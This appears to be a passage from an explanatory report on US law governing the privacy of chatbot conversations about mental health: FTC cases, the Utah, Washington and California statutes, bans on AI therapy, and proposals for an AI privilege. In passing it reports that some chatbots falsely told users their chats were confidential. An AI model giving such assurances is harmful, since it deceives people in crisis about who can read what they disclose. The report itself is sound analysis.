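The FTC could also seek civil penalties, which it had not obtained from BetterHelp. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Bans Telehealth Company From Using Health Information for Advertising* (2024) explains that the government charged Cerebral under two statutes besides Section 5, one on deceptive marketing of addiction treatment and the other on online subscriptions. The settlement set a $10 million penalty, but Cerebral had to pay only $2 million because it could not afford the rest. In a similar case that month, the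 alcohol-treatment service Monument did not have to pay any of its penalty because it could not afford to.

Under the addiction statute, a company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for heavy drinking and lied about the chatbot's privacy might face a fine for a first offence. If the chatbot were for panic attacks, the company might not be fined for the same lie unless it had also broken the subscription law or the Health Breach Notification Rule.

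The FTC sent more than $5 million in refunds to 40,249 people whom Cerebral had continued to charge after they tried to cancel, an average of more than $120 each. The refunds had little to do with privacy, and a patient whose diagnosis appeared on a postcard but who never tried to cancel was not eligible.

From the start, the lawsuit also named Cerebral's founder and former chief executive, Kyle Robertson. The government later added another former Cerebral executive and several other telehealth companies, according to the Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct*. The case against Cerebral's former executives continued after the company settled.

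### The FTC's inquiries into chatbots

In 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page letter that included questions about its handling of personal data, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about how companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

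According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025), the FTC asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, process what users type, develop chatbot characters, test for harm before and after release, and use or share personal information from the conversations. The answers could show whether the companies use what children confide to sell advertising or to keep the children talking.

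The FTC ordered companies to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies have to answer, but the orders do not restrict what the companies may do with users' data. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had earlier called for a study of companion bots and children's mental health, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). As of early October 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers.

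On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI that could lead to enforcement. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the agency has not said whether it has found any violations. According to The Indian Express, investigators will ask whether the companies engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and will probably focus on harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. Misuse of consumer data can also violate the law against such practices, but nothing public suggests that mental-health conversations are a priority.

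Another FTC proposal could affect what chatbots tell people about themselves. On 1 July 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson issued a draft policy statement that would treat some AI outputs as potentially deceptive. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reports that the draft concerns accuracy and ideological manipulation, and that opponents consider it an unconstitutional attempt to regulate speech.

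The idea behind the proposal, which does not focus on therapy, could apply to a chatbot that tells users their chats are confidential, as chatbots from Character.AI and Meta AI reportedly did. If the FTC treated that reply as a claim by the company, it could call the reply deceptive even though no employee wrote it. The company would probably respond that its terms contradicted the chatbot, but that defence is weak if the false assurance appeared in the conversation and the correction was in a document few people read. The First Amendment objection also seems weaker for a false statement about a company's own product than for a chatbot's political opinions.

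The FTC can also challenge claims about what a chatbot can do. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its product as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that claimed without evidence that its AI therapist was as good as a human one. Such a case would protect customers from poor treatment but would not make their conversations more private.

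### How far BetterHelp applies to chatbots

The closest parallel to BetterHelp is an app sold specifically for emotional support. If its developer gave customers' email addresses to Facebook, Facebook would learn that those people had sought help, as it did with BetterHelp. A list of ChatGPT users' email addresses would reveal only that they used a product that nearly half of American adults use. The FTC would have a stronger case if OpenAI gave an advertiser a list of users who had discussed depression, which OpenAI says it does not do.

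The BetterHelp case did not involve the contents of therapy. In the notice that the FTC required it to email to customers, the company said it had not shared messages, transcripts or journal entries with the advertising companies. A verbatim account of someone's suicidal thoughts is far more revealing than the fact that they have had therapy before, so it should be easier to show that disclosing it would cause injury. But the FTC did not have to decide how its rules apply to conversations, and the settlement does not bind other companies.

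The case also left open whether a company may train its own models on what people tell it. The FTC objected that Facebook and others could use BetterHelp's data for their own research and product development, but it did not challenge BetterHelp's use of the data to improve its counselling service. An AI company that trains on its own users' chats is closer to BetterHelp's position than to Facebook's, though a model that repeated a user's confidences to a stranger would raise a different problem.

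The two unfairness charges look most useful for chatbots because they do not depend on a broken promise. But the FTC supported them partly by arguing that customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since BetterHelp had concealed what it was doing. An AI company that warns users before they type that it may use their chats for advertising could reply that anyone who objected was free to stop. The FTC could answer that a person in crisis cannot properly weigh such a warning. That argument seems reasonable, but no court considered it in the BetterHelp case.

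A company could also try to escape an old promise by changing its terms. FTC staff warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic avoided the clearest version of this problem in 2025 by asking existing users to choose and leaving chats they didn't resume under the old terms. OpenAI's decision to let ChatGPT use connected health information outside its separate health space comes closer to being unfair or deceptive, although ChatGPT asks for permission by default. A user who relied on OpenAI's January promise and later clicked through a permission request would have a weaker complaint than one whom OpenAI never asked.

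The FTC argued that BetterHelp's promises had inflated the price of counselling, so refunds would be harder to justify for the many chatbot users who pay nothing. An order could still require a chatbot company to delete data or stop sharing it, but the FTC might have no money to offer free users whose conversations had already reached an advertiser.

### What an FTC order cannot do

The FTC usually acts after the harm has occurred. BetterHelp's practices began in 2013 and ended in December 2020, but the final order came two and a half years later, and customers received their first refunds in June 2024. The FTC alleged that when BetterHelp deleted some customers' data from the advertising platforms, copies remained in those companies' underlying databases. The order required BetterHelp to request deletion, but it could not undo what Facebook's employees had already learned from the data or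 what its software had already inferred.

Enforcement also depends on what the agency's leaders choose to pursue. Under Ferguson, the FTC has generally regulated business less aggressively, according to The Indian Express, though it has continued to bring cases against large technology companies. He has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. A user has little influence over these choices and no right to bring the case if the FTC declines.

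No FTC order protects records from a valid subpoena. BetterHelp's order lets the company keep and disclose data that is "requested by a government agency or required by law, regulation, or court order." Unless therapist-patient privilege or another law prevented it, a judge could therefore still order BetterHelp to produce a customer's records in a lawsuit like the one that exposed a nurse practitioner's Talkspace messages.

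The FTC's order requires BetterHelp to publish a schedule for deleting each type of personal data and bars it from keeping any of that data indefinitely. If an AI company accepted similar terms, it would have fewer old conversations to produce in response to a subpoena.

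## What do state laws add?

Some states limit what companies may do with conversations that HIPAA does not cover. Utah has a statute on mental-health chatbots, Washington protects consumers' health data generally, and California's medical-confidentiality statute covers mental-health apps and, from January 2027, health-care chatbots. Illinois, Nevada and several other states instead restrict AI therapy. None of these laws gives users a privilege, so a court can still order users to hand over their conversations.

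### Utah's limits on selling and sharing

Utah's HB 452 took effect on 7 May 2025. The codified text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), defines a "mental health chatbot" by two conditions. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations "similar to the confidential communications" between a licensed therapist and a client. The supplier must also represent that the product can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental-health condition, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. The definition excludes apps that only play scripted meditations and tools that only match people with human therapists.

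Under Utah law, the supplier of a covered chatbot may not sell users' health information, or anything else they type, to a third party or share it with one. The law protects anyone who is in Utah when they use the chatbot, including visitors, but not Utah residents who use it while in another state.

There are three exceptions. A health-care provider can request the information with the user's consent, and the supplier can send it to the user's health plan if the user asks. The supplier can also give a contractor, such as the AI company whose model writes the replies, the health information needed to make the chatbot work. Both must then follow HIPAA's privacy rules as if the supplier were a covered entity and the contractor its business associate.

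The act's exceptions mention health information but not other messages. Read literally, the act would let a supplier send an AI company a message about panic attacks but not one unrelated to health. A court would probably avoid that result, because a developer that rents its model from another company could hardly operate under it.

Utah also forbids suppliers from choosing or personalising advertisements based on what people type, except when deciding whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The act does not stop a supplier from training its own models on the conversations.

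Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the act. It can fine a supplier up to $2,500 for each violation or take the supplier to court, where a judge can order it to give up money it made and pay that money to injured consumers. The act does not give users a right to sue.

The act also has no exception for subpoenas. A user's lawyer could argue that its ban on sharing therefore blocks them, as courts have held that the Stored Communications Act does. That argument seems weak for a state consumer-protection law, because judges usually expect a legislature to say plainly when it is keeping evidence out of court. Even if the argument blocked a subpoena to the supplier, the act would not stop an opponent from demanding the conversation from the user.

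### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists Washington's My Health My Data Act among the privacy laws that may apply to AI in mental health care. Washington passed it in 2023, mainly out of concern about reproductive-health data, and it applies to far more than chatbots.

Whether the act applies depends on the data, not the product. The act protects personal information that a company can reasonably link to a consumer and that identifies "the consumer's past, present, or future physical or mental health status". This includes conclusions a company draws from other data. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot why their chest tightens before every meeting, and the company's software infers an anxiety disorder, both the message and the inference are probably consumer health data.

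A company needs the consumer's consent to collect this data unless it needs the data to provide a service the consumer requested. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, with a similar exception. Giving data to a contractor that processes it for the company under its instructions does not count as sharing. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. The act does not cover information that HIPAA protects, and it lets companies use or disclose data to deal with security incidents, fraud and other illegal activity.

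Washington's attorney general and consumers can both enforce the act through the state's Consumer Protection Act. But a private plaintiff must show an injury to "business or property", which does not include emotional distress. A woman whose chatbot company sold what she told the chatbot about her miscarriage might therefore have to base her claim on something like the price of her subscription.

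Consumers can also require a company to delete their health data, including backup copies, and to tell others who received the data to delete it too. Deletion may keep more out of court than the rules on selling do. If the parent in the custody dispute had lived in Washington and asked for deletion soon after the conversations, the company might have had nothing left to produce a year later. The right would not have helped once the custody case was foreseeable, or if a court had already ordered the company to keep the messages.

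### California's medical-confidentiality statute

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, originally a law for doctors, hospitals and insurers, now treats some technology companies as health-care providers. A business whose software maintains medical information so that people can manage it or get treatment must meet the same confidentiality standards as a health-care provider (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

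The statute also covers a "mental health digital service". The legislative text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) defines this as an app or website that markets itself as facilitating mental health services and collects and uses information about a consumer's "inferred or diagnosed mental health or substance use disorder". An app that markets itself as help for depression and asks about symptoms easily fits this definition, whether or not it uses AI.

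AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, extends California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA) to "health care chatbots" from 1 January 2027. These are generative AI systems that give adaptive, human-like replies and use information about a person's health or wellness to support a health service. The law covers a chatbot only if a business markets it as "facilitating or supporting health services to a consumer" and, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*, offers it so that consumers can manage their information, or for the diagnosis, treatment or management of a medical condition.

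The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee was concerned that consumer health chatbots often lack clinical oversight and handle highly sensitive data. Its analysis describes the bill as protecting "health care chatbot information". The enacted text uses that phrase to define which chatbots are covered, but does not add it to the definition of medical information, where the legislature had earlier added information from mental-health apps. A message about panic attacks should still qualify as information about a mental condition, but it is less clear whether a remark about sleeping badly before an exam would.

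A covered business may not share or sell medical information, or use it for marketing, unless an exception applies. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), the ban also covers "otherwise using" the information for any purpose not necessary to provide health care. This could restrict training on patients' conversations. A company would have difficulty arguing that improving a general model was necessary for those patients' care, though it might argue that improving the health chatbot was. Patients can authorise other uses, but the statute requires a separate signed authorisation, so accepting the terms of service would probably not be enough.

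California also gives users a better remedy than Utah or Washington. A patient can sue a provider that negligently releases medical information and recover $1,000 without proving harm. A violation is a misdemeanour if it causes economic loss or personal injury. Hunton notes that chatbot businesses will face the same penalties as other providers.

These protections do little against a subpoena. Section 56.10 of California's Civil Code requires a provider to disclose medical information when a court order, a valid subpoena or a search warrant compels it. A human therapist's patient can resist the subpoena by claiming the privilege in the state's Evidence Code. A chatbot user probably cannot, because AB 1979 does not make the business or its software a psychotherapist. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that AB 1979 makes the business a provider only for the purposes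 of the confidentiality statute.

### Does a general chatbot count as a mental-health chatbot?

Whether Utah's act covers ChatGPT or Claude is debatable. Many people have conversations with them that resemble therapy, which helps meet the first condition. Their makers do not usually sell them as therapists, so the second would probably depend on what a reasonable person believes. That person need only believe that the product can "help a user manage" a mental-health condition, and someone who has read about millions of people using chatbots for emotional support might well believe it.

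The act protects everything a Utah user types into a covered chatbot. If ChatGPT counted as a mental-health chatbot, the act's rules on sharing and advertising would also apply to requests for recipes and holiday plans. That would be surprising for a statute with such a specific name, and a judge could avoid it by considering the purpose of the product as a whole. A judge might instead apply the act only to a particular feature or character, but the text refers to a "technology" and does not explain how to separate one into parts.

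A chatbot character called "Psychologist", described in CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, is a better candidate for the act's definition. It claims expertise in "empathy" and "active listening" and responds to anxious messages with reassurance and advice. A notice in smaller type says that it is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. The notice helps the company's case, but the character's name and advice both suggest that it can help with a mental-health problem. Disclosing that a chatbot is AI cannot by itself take a product outside the definition, because the act requires suppliers to make that disclosure.

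Other drafts follow Utah's definition closely. The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to mental health chatbots* (2026), a bill drafted that February, copies both conditions and nearly all of the limits on data. It also defines confidential communications, all of which involve a licensed professional. The comparison in the definition therefore identifies which products the bill would regulate but does not make what people type a confidential communication. Under another clause, nothing in the section on suppliers' legal defences recognises a chatbot as a licensed therapist.

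The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills to state legislators, has posted a narrower draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Transparency and Accountability Act*. It adds a third condition, that the supplier "clearly and frequently markets" the product as a tool for therapy or for managing mental-health conditions. This condition would exclude almost every general-purpose chatbot. The draft keeps Utah's ban on selling and sharing, but its enforcement section authorises the state to act only when a supplier fails to disclose that the chatbot is AI, so a state that adopted it unchanged would have no clear way to enforce the privacy rule.

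The three enacted laws reach different products, and a general chatbot has the strongest claim to coverage in Washington.

| State | What decides coverage | Does it reach a general-purpose chatbot? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Conversations like those with a therapist, and what the supplier claims or a reasonable person would believe | Arguable, but doubtful | A state agency |
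| Washington | Whether the data identifies a person's health status | Probably, for conversations about health | The attorney general and consumers |
| California | Whether the company markets the product for health services | Probably not, unless the company promotes it for health | Public lawyers and patients |

In California, a company's marketing could bring it under the statute. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT's health feature as a way to understand medical records, so the feature looks like a tool for managing health information. Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2026), who wrote AB 1979, responded to the launch of ChatGPT Health in January by warning that OpenAI was opening itself to "the highest possible scrutiny regarding data privacy". It is less clear whether the statute covers a conversation about grief in the ordinary chat window, particularly now that ChatGPT can use connected health records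 in any conversation.

### Laws that restrict AI therapy

The Nevada and Illinois laws focus more on who provides therapy than on what happens to the data. Nevada's AB 406, signed in June 2025, prohibits companies from offering AI systems designed to provide what amounts to professional mental or behavioural health care, and from claiming that an AI system can provide such care. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* adds that Nevada generally limits psychotherapists to using AI for administrative tasks.

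Illinois followed in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Wilson Sonsini explains that nobody may offer therapy through AI in Illinois unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Even then, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. It may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves the plan. The act exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

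California came close to passing a similar restriction in 2026. Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced SB 903, said AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself". The bill would have barred companies from marketing a chatbot's services as therapy and stopped AI from communicating directly with patients as a psychotherapist, unless the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it. Professionals would have had to review AI-generated diagnoses and treatment plans.

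SB 903 would also have required patients' informed consent before AI recorded or transcribed ordinary therapy sessions. Ticking a box in the terms of use would not have counted as consent. Patients could then have refused to let an AI note-taker turn a private conversation into a full transcript.

Associations of psychologists, therapists and counsellors supported the bill, as did the National Union of Healthcare Workers. TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that requiring a clinician's approval would slow the screening tools that help patients reach care. It pointed out that every county in California is short of behavioural-health workers.

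LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records that the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1 on 30 August and the Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979. He thought SB 903's definitions were so broad that they would restrict legitimate clinical tools. He also objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval", and he invited a narrower version. According to National Law Review, Padilla plans to reintroduce the legislation in the session that convenes on 7 December.

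### Why a ban does not make the conversation confidential

A ban on AI therapy restricts what companies may offer, but it does not require a company that breaks the ban to keep its users' messages secret. Transcripts of unlawful sessions can remain on its servers for years. Suppose a woman in Illinois uses an overseas app marketed as an AI therapist. The state can take action against the company, but her former husband's lawyer can still demand the transcript from her in a lawsuit. The Illinois act has a confidentiality clause, but it protects records that licensed professionals keep and communications with them.

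The ban may even weaken her claim to privilege. She would have to persuade a judge to treat the chatbot as a therapist even though it has no licence. The lawyer could respond that the legislature has already decided that software cannot provide therapy. In *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court looked to state law for support. A federal judge who did the same for chatbots would find several laws that reserve therapy for licensed people, and apparently none that protects a conversation with software as if it were therapy.

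States restrict unlicensed therapy to protect patients, so it would be odd if a patient lost protection because a company had broken the law. California already extends its privilege to patients who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a person is a licensed psychotherapist. The state's AB 489, which took effect at the start of 2026, also prohibits AI systems from falsely indicating that they hold a medical licence. A user deceived by a chatbot could cite that violation as evidence that her mistake was the company's fault. But AB 489 is not a privilege statute, so she would still need one that could apply to software.

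Bans also affect how companies describe their products. To stay within the Illinois exemption for self-help, a company has good reason to call its app a wellness companion and to tell users repeatedly that it does not provide therapy. Each notice gives an opponent in court more evidence that the user was not in treatment. In Utah, the same wording could help a company argue that the limits on selling and sharing do not apply to it, although it would still have to address what a reasonable person would believe about the app.

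Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, when the user returns after seven days or more without a session, and whenever the user asks. These disclosures would undercut any claim to privilege based on a mistaken belief that the user was talking to a human therapist.

Utah also offers suppliers a defence under its professional-licensing law if they are accused of acting as unlicensed therapists. According to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*, the supplier must have created and followed a qualifying policy and documented how it developed the chatbot. The defence does not make the chatbot a licensed therapist.

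In the custody dispute, the parent's best argument for privilege depends on the therapist's use of the clinic's chatbot in treatment. But Illinois's restrictions on professionals may prohibit the therapist from letting the chatbot respond therapeutically to the patient. The other parent's lawyer could argue that an unlawful practice cannot be part of treatment. That should not defeat the claim, because the patient did nothing wrong, but the therapist might be reluctant to testify about how she used the chatbot.

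### Which other bills became law in 2026

Legislators introduced far more chatbot bills in 2026 than in 2025. Early in 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. States had enacted five chatbot-specific laws in all of 2025. The paper sorted the bills' provisions into six themes, including transparency, harm prevention, professional licensing and data protection, but not privilege or the use of conversations as evidence.

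Several of the 2026 laws concern AI therapy. According to National Law Review, Colorado and Tennessee prohibit companies from representing AI as a therapist, and Colorado will also stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy from January 2027. Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require psychotherapy to come from a qualified professional. Colorado and Maine let clinicians use AI to suggest treatment plans if they review and approve the results, but Rhode Island generally does not let therapists use AI to determine treatment plans.

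Other laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. According to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), by 18 March Washington's governor had signed HB 2225 and Oregon's legislature had passed SB 1546. Both allow private lawsuits. A Utah bill, HB 438, would have restricted the use of minors' data for advertising and AI training, but it had stalled by then.

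California's Adam's Law, SB 1119, shows how a safety law can make a conversation less private. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. CalMatters' *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids from Technology* (2026) reports that it restricts targeted advertising to young users but also requires reporting of threats of suicide and self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the company must notify the child's parents in some cases.

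A parent who learns of a threat to a child's life may be able to save the child, and therapists break confidentiality for the same reason. But a therapist can decide how much to tell the parents and prepare the child for the conversation. Suppose a 15-year-old writes about suicidal thoughts and, in the same message, about being gay, which his parents do not know. A brief warning that he may be in danger would protect him without revealing the rest of the message. Sending his parents a copy would also tell them he is gay, and some teenagers may stop confiding in chatbots if they expect their parents to see what they write.

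### Federal attempts to override state laws

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the limits on selling and sharing conversations remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

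If Congress overrode state AI laws, the effect would depend largely on how it defined an AI law. Utah's act regulates AI by name, so it would be an obvious target. Washington's act applies equally to period trackers, pharmacy websites and chatbots, so it might survive a federal law aimed only at AI. California's medical-confidentiality statute could lose its new rules for chatbots but keep its older rules for mental-health apps.

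## Should conversations with an AI be privileged?

State laws limit what companies may do with chatbot conversations, but courts can still order their disclosure. A privilege would change that, and no American court or legislature appears to have created a general one for AI. Supporters argue that people need to speak freely to a chatbot for the same reason that patients need to speak freely to a therapist. There is little evidence so far that fear of disclosure in court stops people from doing so. Fairness to people who can't get a therapist is a better argument, but it supports only a narrow privilege created by a legislature rather than by judges.

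### The proposals

Before the dispute over deleted chats, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in an interview with The Atlantic about an AI health coach that society might "decide there's some version of AI privilege", according to Business Insider. He raised the idea again on X in June 2025, after a judge had ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. *The “AI Privilege” Delusion* (White, 2025) quotes his view that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." The next month, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI could have to produce someone's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit, which he called "very screwed up" (Business Today, 2025).

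Altman gave his fullest statement on 16 September 2025 in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). He argued that AI conversations need the "same level of protection" as conversations with doctors and lawyers, and said OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. He accepted some exceptions. Software would look for serious misuse, and people might review threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and dangers on the scale of a massive cyberattack.

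Those exceptions concern what OpenAI's staff may read. Altman did not explain when a judge could order disclosure, who could waive the privilege, or whether a request for a recipe would get the same protection as a confession. OpenAI's posts about the copyright litigation don't address these questions either. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI asked the court to reject the demand for 20 million chats but did not propose a privilege.

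The historian Nils Gilman proposed a more definite rule in a November 2025 New York Times opinion article, reprinted in DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*. He began with the prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom federal authorities accuse of setting a small fire that later reignited as the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. According to the criminal complaint, Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. Months earlier, he had told it how "amazing" it felt to burn a Bible. He pleaded not guilty.

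Gilman's "AI interaction privilege" would protect communications made "for the purpose of seeking counsel or emotional processing". Users could mark a session as protected in the app's settings, or claim the privilege during discovery if the context supported it. A company would have to disclose a conversation if it reasonably believes the user poses an immediate danger to anyone, including themselves, or "has already caused harm". A judge could also order disclosure if someone had used AI to plan or carry out a crime. Gilman would protect the remark about the Bible but not the question about cigarettes, because the question resembled a web search.

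The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) is much shorter, with only one operative sentence. It makes a communication with AI privileged if seeking the same advice from a human professional would have been privileged. The bill lists no exceptions and does not name the holder of the privilege. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer, argued that people must be able to disclose even their own wrongdoing to get the best medical or legal help. Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, reports that Kolodin wanted courts to develop the details because AI changes too fast for the legislature.

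The House passed the bill 53 to 4 on 23 February 2026 and sent it to the state Senate. PRIA's tracking page, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications*, lists it as held on 11 March and shows no later action.

### What OpenAI would gain

A privilege would give OpenAI a stronger reason to refuse demands for its users' chats, which are expensive to produce and can serve as evidence against the company. It might also encourage people to tell ChatGPT more. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, was unimpressed by OpenAI's privacy arguments in the copyright litigation. He told Bloomberg Government that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data (*OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*).

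OpenAI took a different position when a user sued it over privacy. In August 2026 it asked a judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the user had accepted terms under which the company might disclose her prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

None of this shows that Altman is wrong. Therapists benefit from therapist-patient privilege too, and their professional associations urged the Supreme Court to recognise it in *Jaffee*. OpenAI also doesn't contradict itself by describing current law in one case and asking legislators to change it. But the company's interests are a good reason to check who could invoke a new privilege, and against whom.

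### The argument from candour

Gilman and Kolodin both rely mainly on candour. Their argument has four steps:

1. Confiding in a chatbot does people good.
2. Fear of disclosure makes people hold back or stay away.
3. A privilege would remove that fear.
4. The benefit would outweigh the evidence that courts would lose.

Critics dispute even the claim that confiding in a chatbot does people good. The trial of Therabot suggests that a purpose-built chatbot can relieve depression, and many users of general chatbots say they feel better afterwards. *Chatbot, The Snitch*, a post on the criminal-defence lawyer's blog Simple Justice, replies to Gilman that bad answers from chatbots can ruin or end lives, so the law has no reason to encourage people to consult them. The post would consider it an improvement if people stopped confiding in chatbots because courts read their chats aloud. That goes too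 far for people who would otherwise tell nobody. Still, a legislature that considers AI therapy too dangerous to allow, as Illinois's does, is unlikely to want to encourage it with a privilege.

Two studies from a group at Duke University help test whether fear of disclosure holds people back. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental-health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

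Seven of the 21 people believed HIPAA or similar rules covered their conversations. One remembered signing confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed ChatGPT's terms contained something equivalent. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used what they typed, and 13 never read privacy policies.

Ten participants withheld or disguised details. For example, a woman in her sixties or seventies asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old character, then discussed her own life through the character. The other eleven took no precautions, some for more than one reason. Seven decided immediate relief mattered more than possible future harm, five thought precautions were pointless, and five hoped their data would help improve the technology for others.

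About half of this small group did censor themselves, which fits Gilman's argument. But thirteen of the 21 were concerned that employers, insurers or other outsiders would get the conversations, and five worried about hackers, so their fears were mostly not about courts. A privilege would stop an employer from demanding the chats in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop an insurer from buying them or a hacker from stealing them. The seven who thought health-privacy law protected them had even less reason to hold back for fear of a subpoena, so a privilege would bring the law closer to what they believed but wouldn't make them more candid.

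Those interviews took place before the rulings and news coverage of 2025 and 2026, but ignorance still seems widespread. A DuckDuckGo survey found that as many as 75% of respondents did not know that law enforcement could subpoena their chatbot conversations, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*. DuckDuckGo promotes its products as private alternatives, so it has an interest in that result.

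In the second study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined 87 chatbot apps and identified nine privacy and security controls. They then recruited 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Participants imagined talking to a new chatbot about anxiety, low mood or a strained relationship. Each rated four of the nine controls on a seven-point scale for how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot and how protected it would make them feel.

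Some results in the table are odds ratios relative to the ability to delete a conversation. A ratio of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | 1.05 |
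| Opt out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Process messages only on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Account deletion did not differ significantly from deleting a single conversation on either willingness or protection. Anonymous chat also did not differ significantly from deleting a single conversation on willingness, and neither did the identity check on protection.

Participants preferred controls that they understood. Processing messages on the user's device can keep the AI company from ever holding a copy, which protects well against a subpoena to the company. But this control scored lowest on willingness, partly because many people did not know what it meant. One thought it meant continuing the conversation on another device. A privilege would be even harder to understand, because mainly lawyers would know its exceptions and waivers. Another 59 participants (16.7%) doubted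 that any control could give them meaningful protection. A new rule of evidence seems unlikely to quickly change what these people type.

Neither study included questions about a privilege. Both also left out people who avoid chatbots altogether, the group most likely to have been deterred by fear, so the studies cannot show how many people fear has kept away. A few participants in the 2026 study mentioned the law unprompted. One worried that a court might scrutinise the conversations, and another that honesty about mental health could lead to a police visit.

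That second worry would remain under Gilman's proposal, which would require a company to disclose conversations that suggested an immediate danger to the user. A privilege can remove the fear of a former spouse's lawyer, but it does little for someone who fears a welfare check, a data leak or a partner who knows the passcode.

The Supreme Court answered the worry about lost evidence in *Jaffee* by reasoning that, without a privilege, patients would not make many of the damaging statements in the first place. Chatbot users already make such statements without one. Simple Justice points out that people tell neighbours and mechanics things they would hate to hear in court. A privilege for chatbots would therefore begin by removing evidence that exists now, some of which could help an innocent person. Suppose a man is on trial for an assault that another man has remorsefully described to ChatGPT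 in detail. If the privilege were as firm as the one in *Jaffee*, the judge could not override it simply because the defendant needed the conversation.

Supporters of a privilege can reply that users are candid today because they don't know their chats can be used in court. As lawyers use more transcripts and newspapers report it, users may stop confiding in chatbots, and both the evidence and any benefit from the conversations would be lost. The Court's reasoning about therapy would then fit chatbots much better. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody appears to have tested it, for example by comparing what people disclose before and after they learn that a court can order them to produce their chats.

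### Dignity and access to therapy

A privilege might be justified even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Gilman also argues that private thought should be free from state intrusion, whether a person shares it with a lawyer, a therapist or a machine. On this view, it is wrong to use someone's account of a personal crisis as evidence in court, even if she would have written it without a privilege.

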